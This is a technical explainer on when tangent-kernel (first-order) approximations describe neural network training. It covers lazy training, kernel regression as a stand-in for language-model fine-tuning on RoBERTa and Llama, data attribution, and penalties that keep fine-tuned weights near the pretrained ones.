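# Where linear (tangent-kernel) approximations of neural networks hold: fine-tuning, data attribution and predictions about safety training

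## First-order approximation, the tangent kernel and lazy training

The tangent-kernel approximation of a neural network is a simpler model whose outputs match the network's at one setting of the weights and change linearly as the weights move away from it. Theorists developed it around 2018 to explain how very wide networks learn from random initial weights. It is now of more practical interest because most people work with networks that are already trained, and adjust them with a comparatively short round of further training. If the approximation held during that round, we could use linear algebra to work out how the extra training changes the model's outputs and which examples were responsible. Whether it holds depends on the network, the task and what the approximation is used to predict.

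A neural network computes its output from an input and a list of numbers called weights. The gradient of the output lists how fast the output changes with each weight. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates how the loss changes with each weight, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate scales these adjustments.

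Language models are trained in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict words in an enormous body of text and produces the pretrained weights, θ0. Fine-tuning continues training from θ0 on far fewer examples, chosen for a narrower purpose. Safety training aims to make the model refuse harmful requests, be honest or otherwise behave as its developers intend. It uses fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (in which the model produces answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely).

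### The first-order approximation

Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x with weights θ, and take the output to be a single number, such as the score of one possible answer. Around θ0 the first-order approximation is

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0) · (θ − θ0)

Here ∇f(x; θ0) is the gradient at θ0, and the dot multiplies each weight's rate by that weight's change and adds up the products. The linearized model uses this formula in place of the network. It is linear in the weights, but it can be as nonlinear in x as the original network, because the gradient depends on x in a complicated way. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, contrast it with the deep linear network, which drops the nonlinear functions between layers and so is linear in x but nonlinear in its weights.

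The smallest deep linear network, f = a·b·x, shows where the linear approximation goes wrong. With x = 1 and both weights starting at 1, the output is 1 and its derivatives with respect to a and b are b·x = 1 and a·x = 1, so the linearized model is 1 + (a − 1) + (b − 1). If both weights rise to 1.1, the true output is 1.21 and the linearized model gives 1.20. If both rise to 2, the outputs are 4 and 3. The linearized model leaves out the term (a − 1)(b − 1), so weight changes ten times as large make the error a hundred times as large. In larger networks, the error near θ0 also grows with the square of the weight change, multiplied by how quickly the gradient changes.

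### Gradient descent on the linearized model

The empirical tangent kernel, or eNTK, is the inner product of the output gradients on two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

A kernel measures the similarity between inputs, and this one is large when the same weight changes push the outputs on x and x′ in the same direction. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) calls it "empirical" to distinguish the kernel of an actual network, with its particular weights, from the idealized kernel of an infinitely wide one. In the example, K(1, 1) = a² + b², which is 2 at the start and 8 once both weights have reached 2.

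We train the linearized model on inputs x₁, …, x_N with targets y₁, …, y_N. The loss is half the sum of squared errors, and rᵢ is the current error on example i, output minus target.

1. The gradient of the loss is the sum of rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ0) over the examples. One step with learning rate η therefore changes the weights by −η Σ rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ0). The gradients in this sum belong to θ0 and never change.
2. Put that weight change into the first-order formula. The output on any input x moves by −η Σ K(x, xᵢ) rᵢ. The weights have dropped out, and only the kernel at θ0 remains.
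3. Apply this to the training inputs themselves. With the values K(xᵢ, xⱼ) in a matrix K and the errors in a list r, each step turns r into (I − ηK)r, where I is the identity matrix. After t steps the errors are (I − ηK)ᵗ r₀. If K is invertible and η is small enough, they shrink to zero.
4. Add up the movements from step 2 over the whole run.

For a new input x, the sum comes to

f_t(x) = f(x; θ0) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ [I − (I − ηK)ᵗ] (y − f₀)

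and, when training runs to the end,

f_∞(x) = f(x; θ0) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f₀)

where k(x) lists the similarities K(x, xᵢ), y lists the targets and f₀ lists the starting outputs on the training inputs. This is kernel regression, a standard statistical method that predicts from similarity to known examples, applied here to whatever the starting model gets wrong. Nobody has to run the training. One computes the kernel once, inverts a matrix and reads off the answer for any input and any number of steps. The errors shrink fastest along the directions in which K is largest, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, the paper that introduced the kernel, offered as a reason for stopping training early. The closed form needs the squared loss. With the cross-entropy loss common in language modelling one has to follow the steps numerically, though the same fixed kernel still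 drives every one of them.

The toy network also shows why, when reading an experiment, it matters whether the linearized model was evaluated at the real network's trained weights or trained separately. Suppose the target at x = 1 is 4. The real network reaches it with a = b = 2, but the linearized model outputs 3 at those weights. When the linearized model is trained itself, it reaches 4 at a = b = 2.5. So a linearized model may be able to fit a task without describing how the ordinary network fit it.

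### Why the kernel can stand still

The derivation assumes that the gradients keep their values at θ0. In a real network they generally change during training, but extreme width is one condition that prevents this.

To see why, we can widen the example to a sum of n products, f = (1/√n) Σ aᵢbᵢx, with random initial weights. The factor 1/√n keeps the initial output at a moderate size however large n is. Each weight has a gradient of about 1/√n, so if every weight moves by about 1/√n in the helpful direction, the output changes by roughly n × (1/√n) × (1/√n), which is of order one. With a million products, each weight needs to move by only about a thousandth. The kernel is an average of aᵢ² + bᵢ² over all the products, so moves that small barely change it.

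Jacot and colleagues proved the general version for fully connected networks of any depth with smooth nonlinearities and random Gaussian initialization. As the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity, the kernel converges to a fixed function that doesn't depend on the random draw, and it stays there over any bounded stretch of training. The change in each hidden unit shrinks to zero, but together the units still change the output. In a numerical check with four-layer networks, the kernel grew noticeably over 200 steps at width 500 and stayed almost fixed at width 10,000. Lee and colleagues measured the trend more closely by training networks with three hidden layers for 131,072 steps on 128 images of handwritten digits. The relative change in the kernel fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the width.

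Width alone does not keep the kernel fixed, though. If the widened example uses 1/n instead of 1/√n, each gradient drops to about 1/n, so every weight has to change by an amount of order one and the kernel changes too, however large n is. Simon and colleagues describe this as a second kind of infinite-width limit, in which networks do learn features.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced the effect to the scale of the output. They called training lazy when a network and its linearized model, starting from the same weights, stay close until training stops. The weights move so little that the kernel is nearly constant. Their method for producing lazy training works at any width. It subtracts the network's starting output, so that the output begins at zero, and multiplies the result by a large number α. The example becomes α(ab − 1)x. If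 the target output is 3 at x = 1, then with α = 1 both weights must reach 2, and the kernel quadruples. With α = 100, ab need only reach 1.03, so each weight stops at about 1.015, the kernel grows by 3%, and the linear formula gives 2.98 instead of 3.

For the squared loss they also derived a test that one can apply before training. Laziness follows when

κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ × ‖∇²f‖ / ‖∇f‖²

is much smaller than 1. The first factor is the distance between the starting outputs and the targets. The rest compares how fast the gradient turns (∇²f, the second derivatives) with how large it is. For the original a·b·x, κ is 0.1 when the target is 1.2 and 1.5 when the target is 4. The test works in one direction only, since a run with a large κ may still turn out lazy.

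### What ordinary training from scratch does

Forcing a network to be lazy lowers its accuracy, at least in image recognition. Chizat and colleagues trained VGG-11, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. As they raised α, test accuracy dropped and then levelled off. A widened VGG-11 scored 89.7% with ordinary training and 61.7% with α at ten million, where the linear approximation is effectively exact. A widened ResNet, another convolutional design, scored 91.0% and 56.7%. Two older linear methods with fixed features scored 82.3% and 84.2%, better than either linearized network.

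Some of that gap is a numerical problem. The linearized VGG-11 reached only 61.0% accuracy on its training images because the linear system was so badly conditioned that gradient descent made little progress. Chizat and colleagues cite another group's specially designed linearized network, which reached 77.4%, still well below the accuracy of ordinary training.

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested whether normal training is lazy even when nothing forces it to be. They trained ResNet20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 up to some point, froze the gradients there, and continued with the linearized model. When they switched after only three or four passes through the data, test error was at most a third of what it was when they linearized at the random start. When they switched between 30 and 90 passes into a full run of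 200, the linearized model matched ordinary training.

The kernel also changed rapidly for the first two or three passes, then kept drifting at a slow, steady rate. Using a tiny learning rate did not make the approximation accurate, since even very slow nonlinear training beat the linearized version during those first passes. In *Taylorized Training* (2020), a linearized four-layer convolutional network likewise stalls after the opening phase, while adding quadratic, cubic and quartic terms to the expansion brings it progressively closer to full training.

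The most likely explanation is feature learning. A linearized model has a fixed set of features, the gradients at θ0, and training changes only their coefficients. At a random initialization, these features are random functions of the input. An ordinary network changes its features as it trains. Chizat and colleagues show the difference with a two-layer network trained on data generated by three neurons. When the starting weights are small, the network's neurons rotate to align with those three. When they are large, the neurons barely move, and the network still fits the training data but predicts new data worse. This is also why, as Simon and colleagues note, linearized models tend to overestimate how many examples a real network needs.

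There is some dispute about how much a network's hidden representations change in the lazy regime. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) presents a ReLU network whose hidden representations do evolve in this regime. If that is right, lazy training can involve some feature learning, but it still reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### One step, or the whole run

A failed expansion at θ0 is compatible with first-order reasoning that works very well for each separate step of training. Any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, exploit this by making a fresh approximation at every step, with the gradient recomputed at the current weights, and adding up the results:

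f(x; θ_T) ≈ f(x; θ0) + Σ ∇f(x; θ_{t−1}) · (θ_t − θ_{t−1})

In the a·b·x example, the true value is 4 and the single expansion at θ0 gives 3. Ten equal steps from 1 to 2 give 3.9, and a hundred give 3.99. Jeffares and colleagues trained a three-layer network of width 200 to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, and found the stepwise sum orders of magnitude more accurate than the single expansion. They needed a small learning rate, and an even smaller one with Adam, an optimizer that takes larger steps because it rescales the gradient.

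The stepwise sum needs the gradients at every intermediate set of weights, which exist only after someone has run the training. It can therefore show what each batch of examples contributed to a finished run, but it can't predict from θ0 where the run will end up. The closed-form prediction above can, because its kernel never changes.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, define kernel behaviour by two conditions. The output must change at each training step as the first-order formula predicts, and the gradients must stay approximately as they were before training. Almost any network meets the first condition if the steps are small enough, but predicting a whole run from its starting point depends on the second.

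### Why a pretrained start might help

The kernel derivation doesn't require θ0 to be random, so the eNTK can be computed at any weights. At pretrained weights, its features are no longer random functions, because the network has already learned from a great deal of data. Fort and colleagues found that once their network had been through enough ordinary training, a frozen kernel did as well as continuing normally. This gives some reason to expect that pretraining matters too, and it may make a frozen kernel work well for fine-tuning. The analogy is loose, because Fort and colleagues kept training on the same images, whereas fine-tuning brings in new data and often a new objective. Two models with equal test error can also still give different answers. A 2022 result by Wei and colleagues, which Malladi and colleagues cite as their inspiration, is closer to fine-tuning. Kernel regression at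 pretrained weights came within six percentage points of actual fine-tuning on several image recognition tasks.

A pretrained model may also have less left to learn. The first factor in κ is the distance between the starting outputs and the targets, and a model trained on millions of reviews probably already favours the right word when choosing between "great" and "terrible" to complete one. Malladi and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions on the network, fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour in the limit of infinite width if a prompt casts the task as a fill-in-the-blank problem and ever wider pretrained models come ever closer to solving it perfectly before fine-tuning. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) contains a related proof that the kernel stays stable from a pretrained start in sufficiently wide networks,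 including transformer decoders, the design behind current language models. A real model of fixed width may not be close to either limit, and when Malladi and colleagues tested a small language model, they found kernel behaviour on some tasks but not others.

The argument from small starting errors applies less well to safety training than to classifying film reviews. Developers often want to replace an answer the pretrained model would readily give with one it would rarely give, such as a refusal. The outputs then start far from their targets, which makes κ larger, and the guarantee of lazy training may not apply.

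## When fine-tuning a language model behaves like kernel regression

Most work on this question starts from experiments by Malladi and colleagues. They fine-tuned a small language model on 14 classification tasks, ran kernel regression on the same examples, and checked whether fine-tuning had changed the model as a frozen kernel predicts. By their fairly loose criteria, it had done so on eight tasks.

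### Why equal accuracy is weak evidence

The idea came from image recognition. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) took residual networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and gave each a new, randomly initialized output layer. They adapted the networks to new datasets by fine-tuning all the weights, by kernel regression with the eNTK, and by linear regression on the activations of the last layer, which leaves the earlier layers unchanged. On CIFAR-100, the error rates were 15.9% for fine-tuning, 19.0% for the kernel and 33.9% for the last layer. On Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, they were 15.3%, 21.3% and 33.7%. Kernel regression therefore keeps most of the advantage that fine-tuning has over retraining the last layer, even though its gradients never change.

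Wei and colleagues also examined why a pretrained kernel beats a random one. After pretraining, the correct labels line up much better with the directions in which the kernel is largest, which kernel regression learns fastest.

If a training run follows the frozen kernel, kernel regression produces the same model, so the two must be about equally accurate. But similar accuracy doesn't show that the run followed the kernel, because a linearized model may fit a task without describing how the real network fit it, as in the a·b·x example. Sometimes kernel regression does better than fine-tuning. On MR, a set of film reviews, Malladi and colleagues got 84.7% accuracy from kernel regression and 83.2% from fine-tuning with 16 examples per class. They suggest that kernel regression can give odd examples a low weight, while fine-tuning is more exposed to their noisy gradients. If that is right, the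 two methods reached similar accuracy in different ways.

They therefore tested their two conditions for kernel behaviour directly. The first, linearization, is that the output changes as the gradient predicts. The second, fixed features, is that the gradient stays as it was before training.

### A kernel for Adam

The kernel K(x, x′) describes training with plain gradient descent or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses only a few examples per step. Most people fine-tune language models with Adam, so Malladi and colleagues derived the kernel for it.

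We write χ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which for the squared loss is the error. With frozen gradients, an SGD step on a single example x_t changes the output on any input x by −η χ_t K(x, x_t), as before.

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient g and another of g², and it divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square. Early in fine-tuning, with a small learning rate, the gradient hardly changes from one step to the next. The ratio is then close to g/|g|, which is either +1 or −1. Every weight moves by the same amount η, and the gradient decides only whether it goes up or down. Putting this step into the first-order approximation gives

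f(x; θ_t) − f(x; θ_{t−1}) ≈ −η sign(χ_t) K_sign(x, x_t)

K_sign(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ0) · sign(∇f(x′; θ0))

where the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient by +1 or −1.

This can reverse the sign of the prediction. Suppose a network has two weights, and its gradient is (2, −1) on x and (0.1, 3) on x′. The ordinary kernel is 0.2 − 3 = −2.8, so an SGD step that raises the output on x′ lowers it on x. Under the sign rule, the same step increases both weights by η, so the output on x rises by (2 − 1)η = η. The sign kernel is also asymmetric, because a step that raises the output on x changes the weights by (+η, −η) and lowers the output on x′ by 2.9η.

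Ordinary kernel regression needs a symmetric kernel, and K_sign is asymmetric, so Malladi and colleagues used a special solver for it. They also tried a symmetric version that takes the sign of both gradients. The two gave similar results on most tasks, but on TREC, which sorts questions into six types, the asymmetric kernel scored 21.0% with 64 examples per class and the symmetric one 82.0%. They attribute the gap to the solver, because the asymmetric kernel is the one that follows from the theory.

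Replacing Adam with the sign rule did little harm: actual fine-tuning with sign steps scored 77.4% on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, against 76.9% with Adam. But the derivation covers only early training. Malladi and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel can describe Adam in general, for example late in training when the batches are large.

### Tasks that the pretrained model nearly solves

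Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour at infinite width for what they call natural tasks. On these tasks, before any fine-tuning, χ shrinks to zero on every example as the pretrained model gets wider.

They use a three-layer linear network to explain why a small χ helps, but the a·b·x example works the same way. Take x = 1, both weights at 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a target of 4. Then χ is −3, and one step of gradient descent raises each weight by 0.3. The first-order formula predicts that the output rises by 0.6, and the term it leaves out is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 15% of the prediction. If the target is 1.03 instead, each weight rises by only 0.003 and the missing term is 0.15% of the prediction. The first-order change is proportional to χ and the error to χ², so the approximation improves as the output gets closer to the target.

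Fine-tuning can behave like kernel regression even if pretraining was not lazy and the network learned features extensively, provided that little remains to be learned when fine-tuning begins. A new, randomly initialized output layer breaks this condition because the model's answers then start out wrong at any width. This makes the results of Wei and colleagues more puzzling, since their networks had random output layers and the kernel still came close to fine-tuning in accuracy.

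The proof also assumes that the network belongs to a broad class, including transformers, for which theorists can track how quantities scale with width. The network's output must stay bounded but still be able to change, its nonlinearities must be smooth, and the number of training steps must stay fixed as the width grows. For sign-based training, the learning rate must also shrink along with χ. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, the hard part of extending such proofs to transformers is multi-head attention, which lets a transformer combine information from different positions in a text.

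To see how close real models are to this limit, Malladi and colleagues compared the average χ in two versions of RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks in a text. The hidden layers are 768 units wide in the base version and 1,024 in the large one. From the base to the large version, χ fell on four of nine tasks, rose on three and stayed the same on two. On MR it fell from 0.32 to 0.25, but on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, it rose from 0.49 to 0.52. The large model is also deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width. Still, a model that gives each of two answers a probability of one half has a χ of about 0.5, so on several tasks the pretrained models were close to guessing. The theorem offers a plausible mechanism for kernel behaviour, but we can't use it to predict whether a given model of ordinary size will behave this way.

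### Fourteen tasks on RoBERTa

Malladi and colleagues ran their main experiments on RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights, using 14 tasks. In eight tasks, the model classifies a single text, such as a review by its sentiment or a news story by its topic. In the other six, it classifies a pair of texts, for example by whether one sentence follows from the other. For each task, they drew five random training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64.

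They added a short prompt with a blank to each input, for example "It was ___." after a film review, and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" as ways to fill it. Because the pretrained model already does well on some tasks, they let kernel regression start from its scores and learn a correction. With 64 examples per class, the average accuracies, in per cent, included these:

| Task | Pretrained | Kernel regression | Fine-tuning with SGD |
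|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 79.0 | 89.2 | 89.7 |
| CR (product reviews) | 86.2 | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| RTE (entailment, two classes) | 53.1 | 66.5 | 68.9 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 51.2 | 67.3 | 72.8 |
| MNLI (entailment, three classes) | 48.1 | 60.4 | 68.7 |
| SNLI (entailment, three classes) | 49.8 | 65.5 | 77.3 |
| TREC (question types) | 27.4 | 77.8 | 93.2 |

The kernel performs nearly as well as fine-tuning on reviews. On SNLI and TREC, it performs much better than the pretrained model but still scores below fine-tuning, by 12 points on SNLI and 15 on TREC.

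Malladi and colleagues count a task as solved by the kernel if the kernel reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned score. They report that it solves 12 of the 14 tasks, and that 8 of those 12 also show kernel behaviour. The count of 12 looks high. On average SGD scores, the kernel falls below 90% on TREC, MNLI and SNLI at both sample sizes, and with Adam it narrowly misses 90% on QNLI at 64 examples. Excluding these four leaves 10 tasks, which is also the number Malladi and colleagues give elsewhere for tasks where the kernel stays within 10% of fine-tuning.

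The gap between the kernel and SGD can widen with more data. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, the kernel scored 0.5 points below SGD with 16 examples per class, 3.6 below with 64 and 8.5 below with 512. Larger training sets probably let the fine-tuned network learn features that the frozen gradients lack, although the study doesn't isolate the cause.

### How strict the criteria are

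The formal definition of kernel behaviour involves limits and has no numerical cut-offs. Malladi and colleagues set the cut-offs by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying numbers. This is useful because each of the three criteria can be met by some poor approximations.

The 90% rule is a weak test when the pretrained model is already good. On CR, the model scored 86.2% before any training and 93.0% after fine-tuning with Adam on 16 examples per class. The first score is already 93% of the second, so a kernel that did no better than the pretrained model would have passed.

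One test of linearization is to put the fine-tuned weights into the linearized model and measure its accuracy. Later studies used this post-hoc linearization on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The model passes if it recovers at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. On SST-2, fine-tuning with Adam on 64 examples per class raised accuracy from 79.0% to 89.3%, and the linearized model scored 88.6%, recovering 93% of the gain. On SST-5, which has five grades of sentiment instead of two, it recovered about 65%. Both results pass, but it would be risky to predict anything subtle with an approximation that misses about a third of the accuracy gain.

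The failures on SNLI and MNLI are clearer. On SNLI, the linearized model recovered only about a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning with 64 examples per class. With 16 examples per class it scored 47.2%, below the pretrained model's 49.8%. On MNLI it also scored below the pretrained model, at 43.6% compared with 48.1%. In these cases, the weights found by fine-tuning work only with the higher-order terms that the linearized model drops.

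To test whether features stay fixed, Malladi and colleagues computed the kernel before and after fine-tuning and averaged the relative change over its entries. They accept any average below 2.0, which allows a typical entry to change by up to twice its original size. The changes were usually much smaller. With SGD and 64 examples per class, the average was 0.66 on SST-2 and 0.37 on MR, but 9.63 on TREC. A change of 66% is still large for a kernel that is supposed to be constant, although entries that start near zero can inflate the average.

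The average change on SNLI was 0.75, hardly more than on SST-2, yet the linear approximation works well on SST-2 and badly on SNLI. So this measure can detect a gross failure like the one on TREC, but not the failure on SNLI. An average over all pairs of inputs may hide changes in the few directions that separate the classes.

### What the prompt does

The usual alternative to prompting is to attach a new classifier to the pretrained model and train everything together. To give this method a fair test, Malladi and colleagues first fitted the classifier with the rest of the network frozen, but the kernel still did much worse than fine-tuning. On SST-2 with 16 examples per class, fine-tuning scored 79.7% and the kernel 62.3% without a prompt, compared with 89.0% and 88.3% with one.

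This comparison changes the output layer as well as the wording. A cleaner one keeps the words "great" and "terrible" but removes the rest of the prompt, so that the blank directly follows the review. On SST-2, fine-tuning's accuracy dropped only slightly, to 88.1%, but the kernel's fell to 78.3%. Fine-tuning can apparently make up for a missing prompt by changing the network's features, which a frozen kernel can't do. An automatically chosen prompt brought the kernel back to 88.6%, so the exact wording matters less than having a prompt that makes sense.

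Malladi and colleagues use the same idea to explain most of the tasks that don't show kernel behaviour. The prompt for TREC is only a blank and a colon before the question, which barely indicates that the model should name the type of question. For MNLI and SNLI, the model has to put "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" between two sentences, and "Maybe" makes the result ungrammatical. QNLI uses "Yes" and "No" in the same position, often after a question that has no yes-or-no answer. In MPQA, where the task is to classify an opinion as positive or negative, many inputs are only a word or two long, and "It was great" is odd after them.

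These explanations were proposed after the results were known, so they are conjectures. The TREC scores are consistent with the idea that the prompt interfered. TREC is one of the few tasks on which the kernel did better without a prompt, scoring 81.9% against 77.8% with one, using 64 examples per class. The entailment tasks show no sign of such interference. On SNLI, removing the prompt lowered the kernel's accuracy from 65.5% to 50.1%.

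### The learning rate and the entailment tasks

A kernel can classify accurately even when fine-tuning does not behave like kernel regression. On AG News, a task that sorts news stories into four topics, the kernel scored 85.6% with 64 examples per class, and SGD scored 86.8%. But fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour, and when SGD was used with 16 examples per class, the kernel entries changed by an average of 3.52, well over the limit of 2.0.

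Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate, which they chose from several for its accuracy on held-out examples. They argue that a very small learning rate should also solve the task, since the kernel can, but that the best run used a larger one and followed a more complicated path. If they are right, kernel behaviour depends on the particular run as well as on the model and the task. Developers generally choose learning rates by how well the resulting model performs and have no reason to prefer ones that keep training linear.

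Some methods deliberately restrict how fine-tuning changes a model. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats fine-tuning with a regularizer as kernel regression. Malladi and colleagues proved that if full fine-tuning with SGD already shows kernel behaviour, LoRA of high enough rank nearly preserves the kernel.

The entailment tasks are harder to explain. If kernel behaviour depends on how much the model has left to learn, it should be strongest where the pretrained model already does well. On MNLI and SNLI, the pretrained model scores 48% and 50%, well above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, yet the kernel falls well short of fine-tuning. On QNLI and RTE, the pretrained model scores 51% and 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and the kernel comes much closer to fine-tuning.

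The 90% rule may explain part of this, because it is easy to pass on tasks where fine-tuning achieves little. But the pattern also appears in the share of the fine-tuning gain that the kernel recovers. With SGD and 64 examples per class, that share is about 85% on RTE and 75% on QNLI, against 60% on MNLI and 57% on SNLI. Even on QNLI, the linearized model recovered only 40% of the gain from Adam, so the kernel's fair accuracy there is again weak evidence about the actual run. Malladi and colleagues leave the cause of the pattern as an open question, but the pattern means that a pretrained model's accuracy isn't a reliable guide to whether its fine-tuning will be linear.

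### Larger models that generate text

RoBERTa-base is tiny by current standards, and it fills in missing words rather than writing whole answers as today's chatbots do. Two later studies applied the kernel to other models.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, used kernel regression instead of fine-tuning to reduce the computation needed to estimate how much each training example helps. They measured this with Shapley values, which average the change in test accuracy from adding an example to training subsets of every size. Computing these values normally takes a very large number of training runs. With a frozen kernel, one can compute the full matrix once and select the rows and columns for each subset.

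This is a finer test than overall accuracy, since the kernel has to get each example's contribution right. On BERT, another small model that fills in blanks, the correlation between the kernel's values and those from real fine-tuning was 0.70 on SST-2, 0.57 on MR, 0.84 on MRPC and 0.78 on RTE. For a rival shortcut that trains the real model for a single pass, the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.68. The reference values come from random sampling, and noise in them would lower all these correlations. Still, the kernel's correlations were lowest on the two sentiment tasks, where RoBERTa's kernel had matched fine-tuning almost exactly in accuracy. The method also helped to find mislabelled examples for Llama 2, which does generate text, but only on classification tasks.

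Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, measured kernel stability in much larger generative models, including Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which have about 8 billion weights each. They fine-tuned the models on financial, medical, legal and psychological tasks and used cosine similarity to compare the kernel matrix after each pass through the data with the initial matrix. Cosine similarity is 1 when two matrices are proportional, so it ignores uniform growth of the kernel, which they argue only speeds up training. The similarity was mostly above 0.99, and in one set of runs with Llama it stayed near 0.999 for up to 50 passes. In a comparison of four models on the financial task, the lowest value was 0.959, for Llama with LoRA after the first pass. From the second pass on, the lowest values were between 0.985 and 0.988, for Qwen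 with all its weights fine-tuned.

These numbers make the kernel look more stable than it is. Suppose two examples from opposite classes each have a kernel value of 101 with themselves and 99 with each other. Training then moves the two outputs together at a rate of 101 + 99 = 200 and pulls them apart at a rate of 101 − 99 = 2. If the values change to 100.1 and 99.9, the outputs separate at a tenth of the original speed, but the cosine similarity between the two matrices is still 0.99996. When inputs have a lot in common, the shared part dominates the similarity, and the part that distinguishes the classes has little effect on it. At a similarity of 0.99, the theorem in the same paper allows a deviation from the frozen-kernel prediction of up to about 14% of the size of the whole kernel times the size of the error signal, which could easily be much larger than slow changes such as the separation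 in this example.

They also compared kernel regression with fine-tuning on Llama, using 1,000 training examples. The kernel scored 71.6% on finance against 77.3% for fine-tuning, 54.5% against 52.4% on law, and 88.4% against 85.1% on psychology, so it met the 90% rule on all three. But Llama without fine-tuning averages 72.5%, 58.9% and 78.8% on the same tasks, which would also meet the rule. On law, it scores higher than both methods because fine-tuning on so little data made the model worse.

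The kernel was still useful for choosing data. When Wang, Liu and colleagues used it to pick 9,000 extra training examples, Llama's average score rose from 67.9% to 76.6%, compared with 74.3% for a random choice. But a kernel can rank examples well without describing a whole training run. The similarity scores and regression results can't replace the more direct test, which would be to put the fine-tuned weights of one of these 8-billion-weight models into its linearized version, as Malladi and colleagues did with RoBERTa.

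## Keeping fine-tuning close to the pretrained weights

Developers will find it hard to predict whether fine-tuning will behave like kernel regression, but they can try to make it do so. Keeping the weights near θ0 should help because it reduces the error of the first-order approximation. Developers can penalize distance from θ0, restrict the update with LoRA, or stop training early.

### A penalty on distance

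In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Afzal and colleagues fine-tune by minimizing

Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)² + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ0‖²

The second term is the squared distance from the pretrained weights, and λ sets its strength. Each training step reduces the errors as usual, then pulls the weights back towards θ0 by a fraction ηλ of their distance from it.

In the a·b·x example with a target of 4, training without a penalty reaches the target, but the first-order formula gives 3 at the trained weights. With λ = 10, training settles at a = b ≈ 1.52, where the output is 2.30 and the formula gives 2.03. The error drops from 1 to 0.27, but the network covers less than half the distance to its target. A penalty can make a run more linear just by making the model learn less, so it is useful only if some value of λ improves the approximation without hurting accuracy.

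Afzal and colleagues also apply the penalty only when moving back towards θ0 would lower the training error, so it never makes the fit worse. This weakens the penalty considerably. In the a·b·x example, moving back raises the error at every point on the way to the target, so the penalty would stay off unless a step overshot the target. Their main bounds assume a constant penalty, while their experiments use this selective one.

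### How far the weights and outputs can drift

The bounds depend on four quantities:

- E is the size of the starting error on the training set.
- L is the most that the training outputs can change per unit of weight movement.
- M is the most that their gradient can change per unit of weight movement.
- t is training time, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

With a constant λ, the weights obey

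‖θ_t − θ0‖ ≤ 2LE (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

The errors can push the weights at a speed of at most 2LE, where the 2 comes from differentiating the square. Without a penalty, the weights could keep moving at that speed, so the bound at time t would be 2LEt. The penalty pulls the weights back toward their pretrained values, and this pull grows with distance until it balances the push, so the weights never move further than 2LE/λ.

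L and M only have to hold within some radius r of θ0, so the weights must stay within that radius. A penalty of at least λ₀ = 2LE/r guarantees this for the whole run, while a weaker penalty guarantees it only up to a certain time.

The bound on outputs is

‖f(X; θ_t) − f_lin(X; θ̄_t)‖ ≤ 2L²E (4ME/λ + 1) (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

where X stands for the training inputs and θ̄_t for the weights of the linearized model, which trains separately for the same time. The term 4ME/λ covers changes in the kernel, and a stronger penalty shrinks it. The +1 has a different origin, which becomes clear only in the appendix. There, the equation for the linearized model contains no penalty. The theorem therefore compares a network that is pulled back towards θ0 with a linearized model that is free to move. Even if the network were perfectly linear (M = 0), the two would drift apart, and the +1 allows for that.

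This makes the result weaker than it looks, because a penalty can widen the gap that the theorem bounds. In the a·b·x example with λ = 10, the network stops at 2.30 while the unpenalized linearized model continues to 4. Without a penalty, both reach 4. For runs shorter than 1/(2ME), the bound is also smallest with no penalty.

The bound also keeps growing with training time, at a nearly constant rate once t is well past 1/λ, even if both models have settled. Neither model's training error ever exceeds E, so their outputs can't differ by more than 2E, and the bound is no longer useful once it passes that value, as it does in any long enough run. With a large λ, this happens at about t = 1/L². By then, gradient descent on the linearized model has removed at most about 86% of the part of the error that it reduces fastest, and possibly very little of the rest.

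The bound is also hard to evaluate numerically. Afzal and colleagues estimate how sensitive RoBERTa's outputs are by comparing outputs on different inputs, but L and M describe the response to changes in the weights. Without L and M, we can't calculate λ₀.

### What the penalty did to RoBERTa

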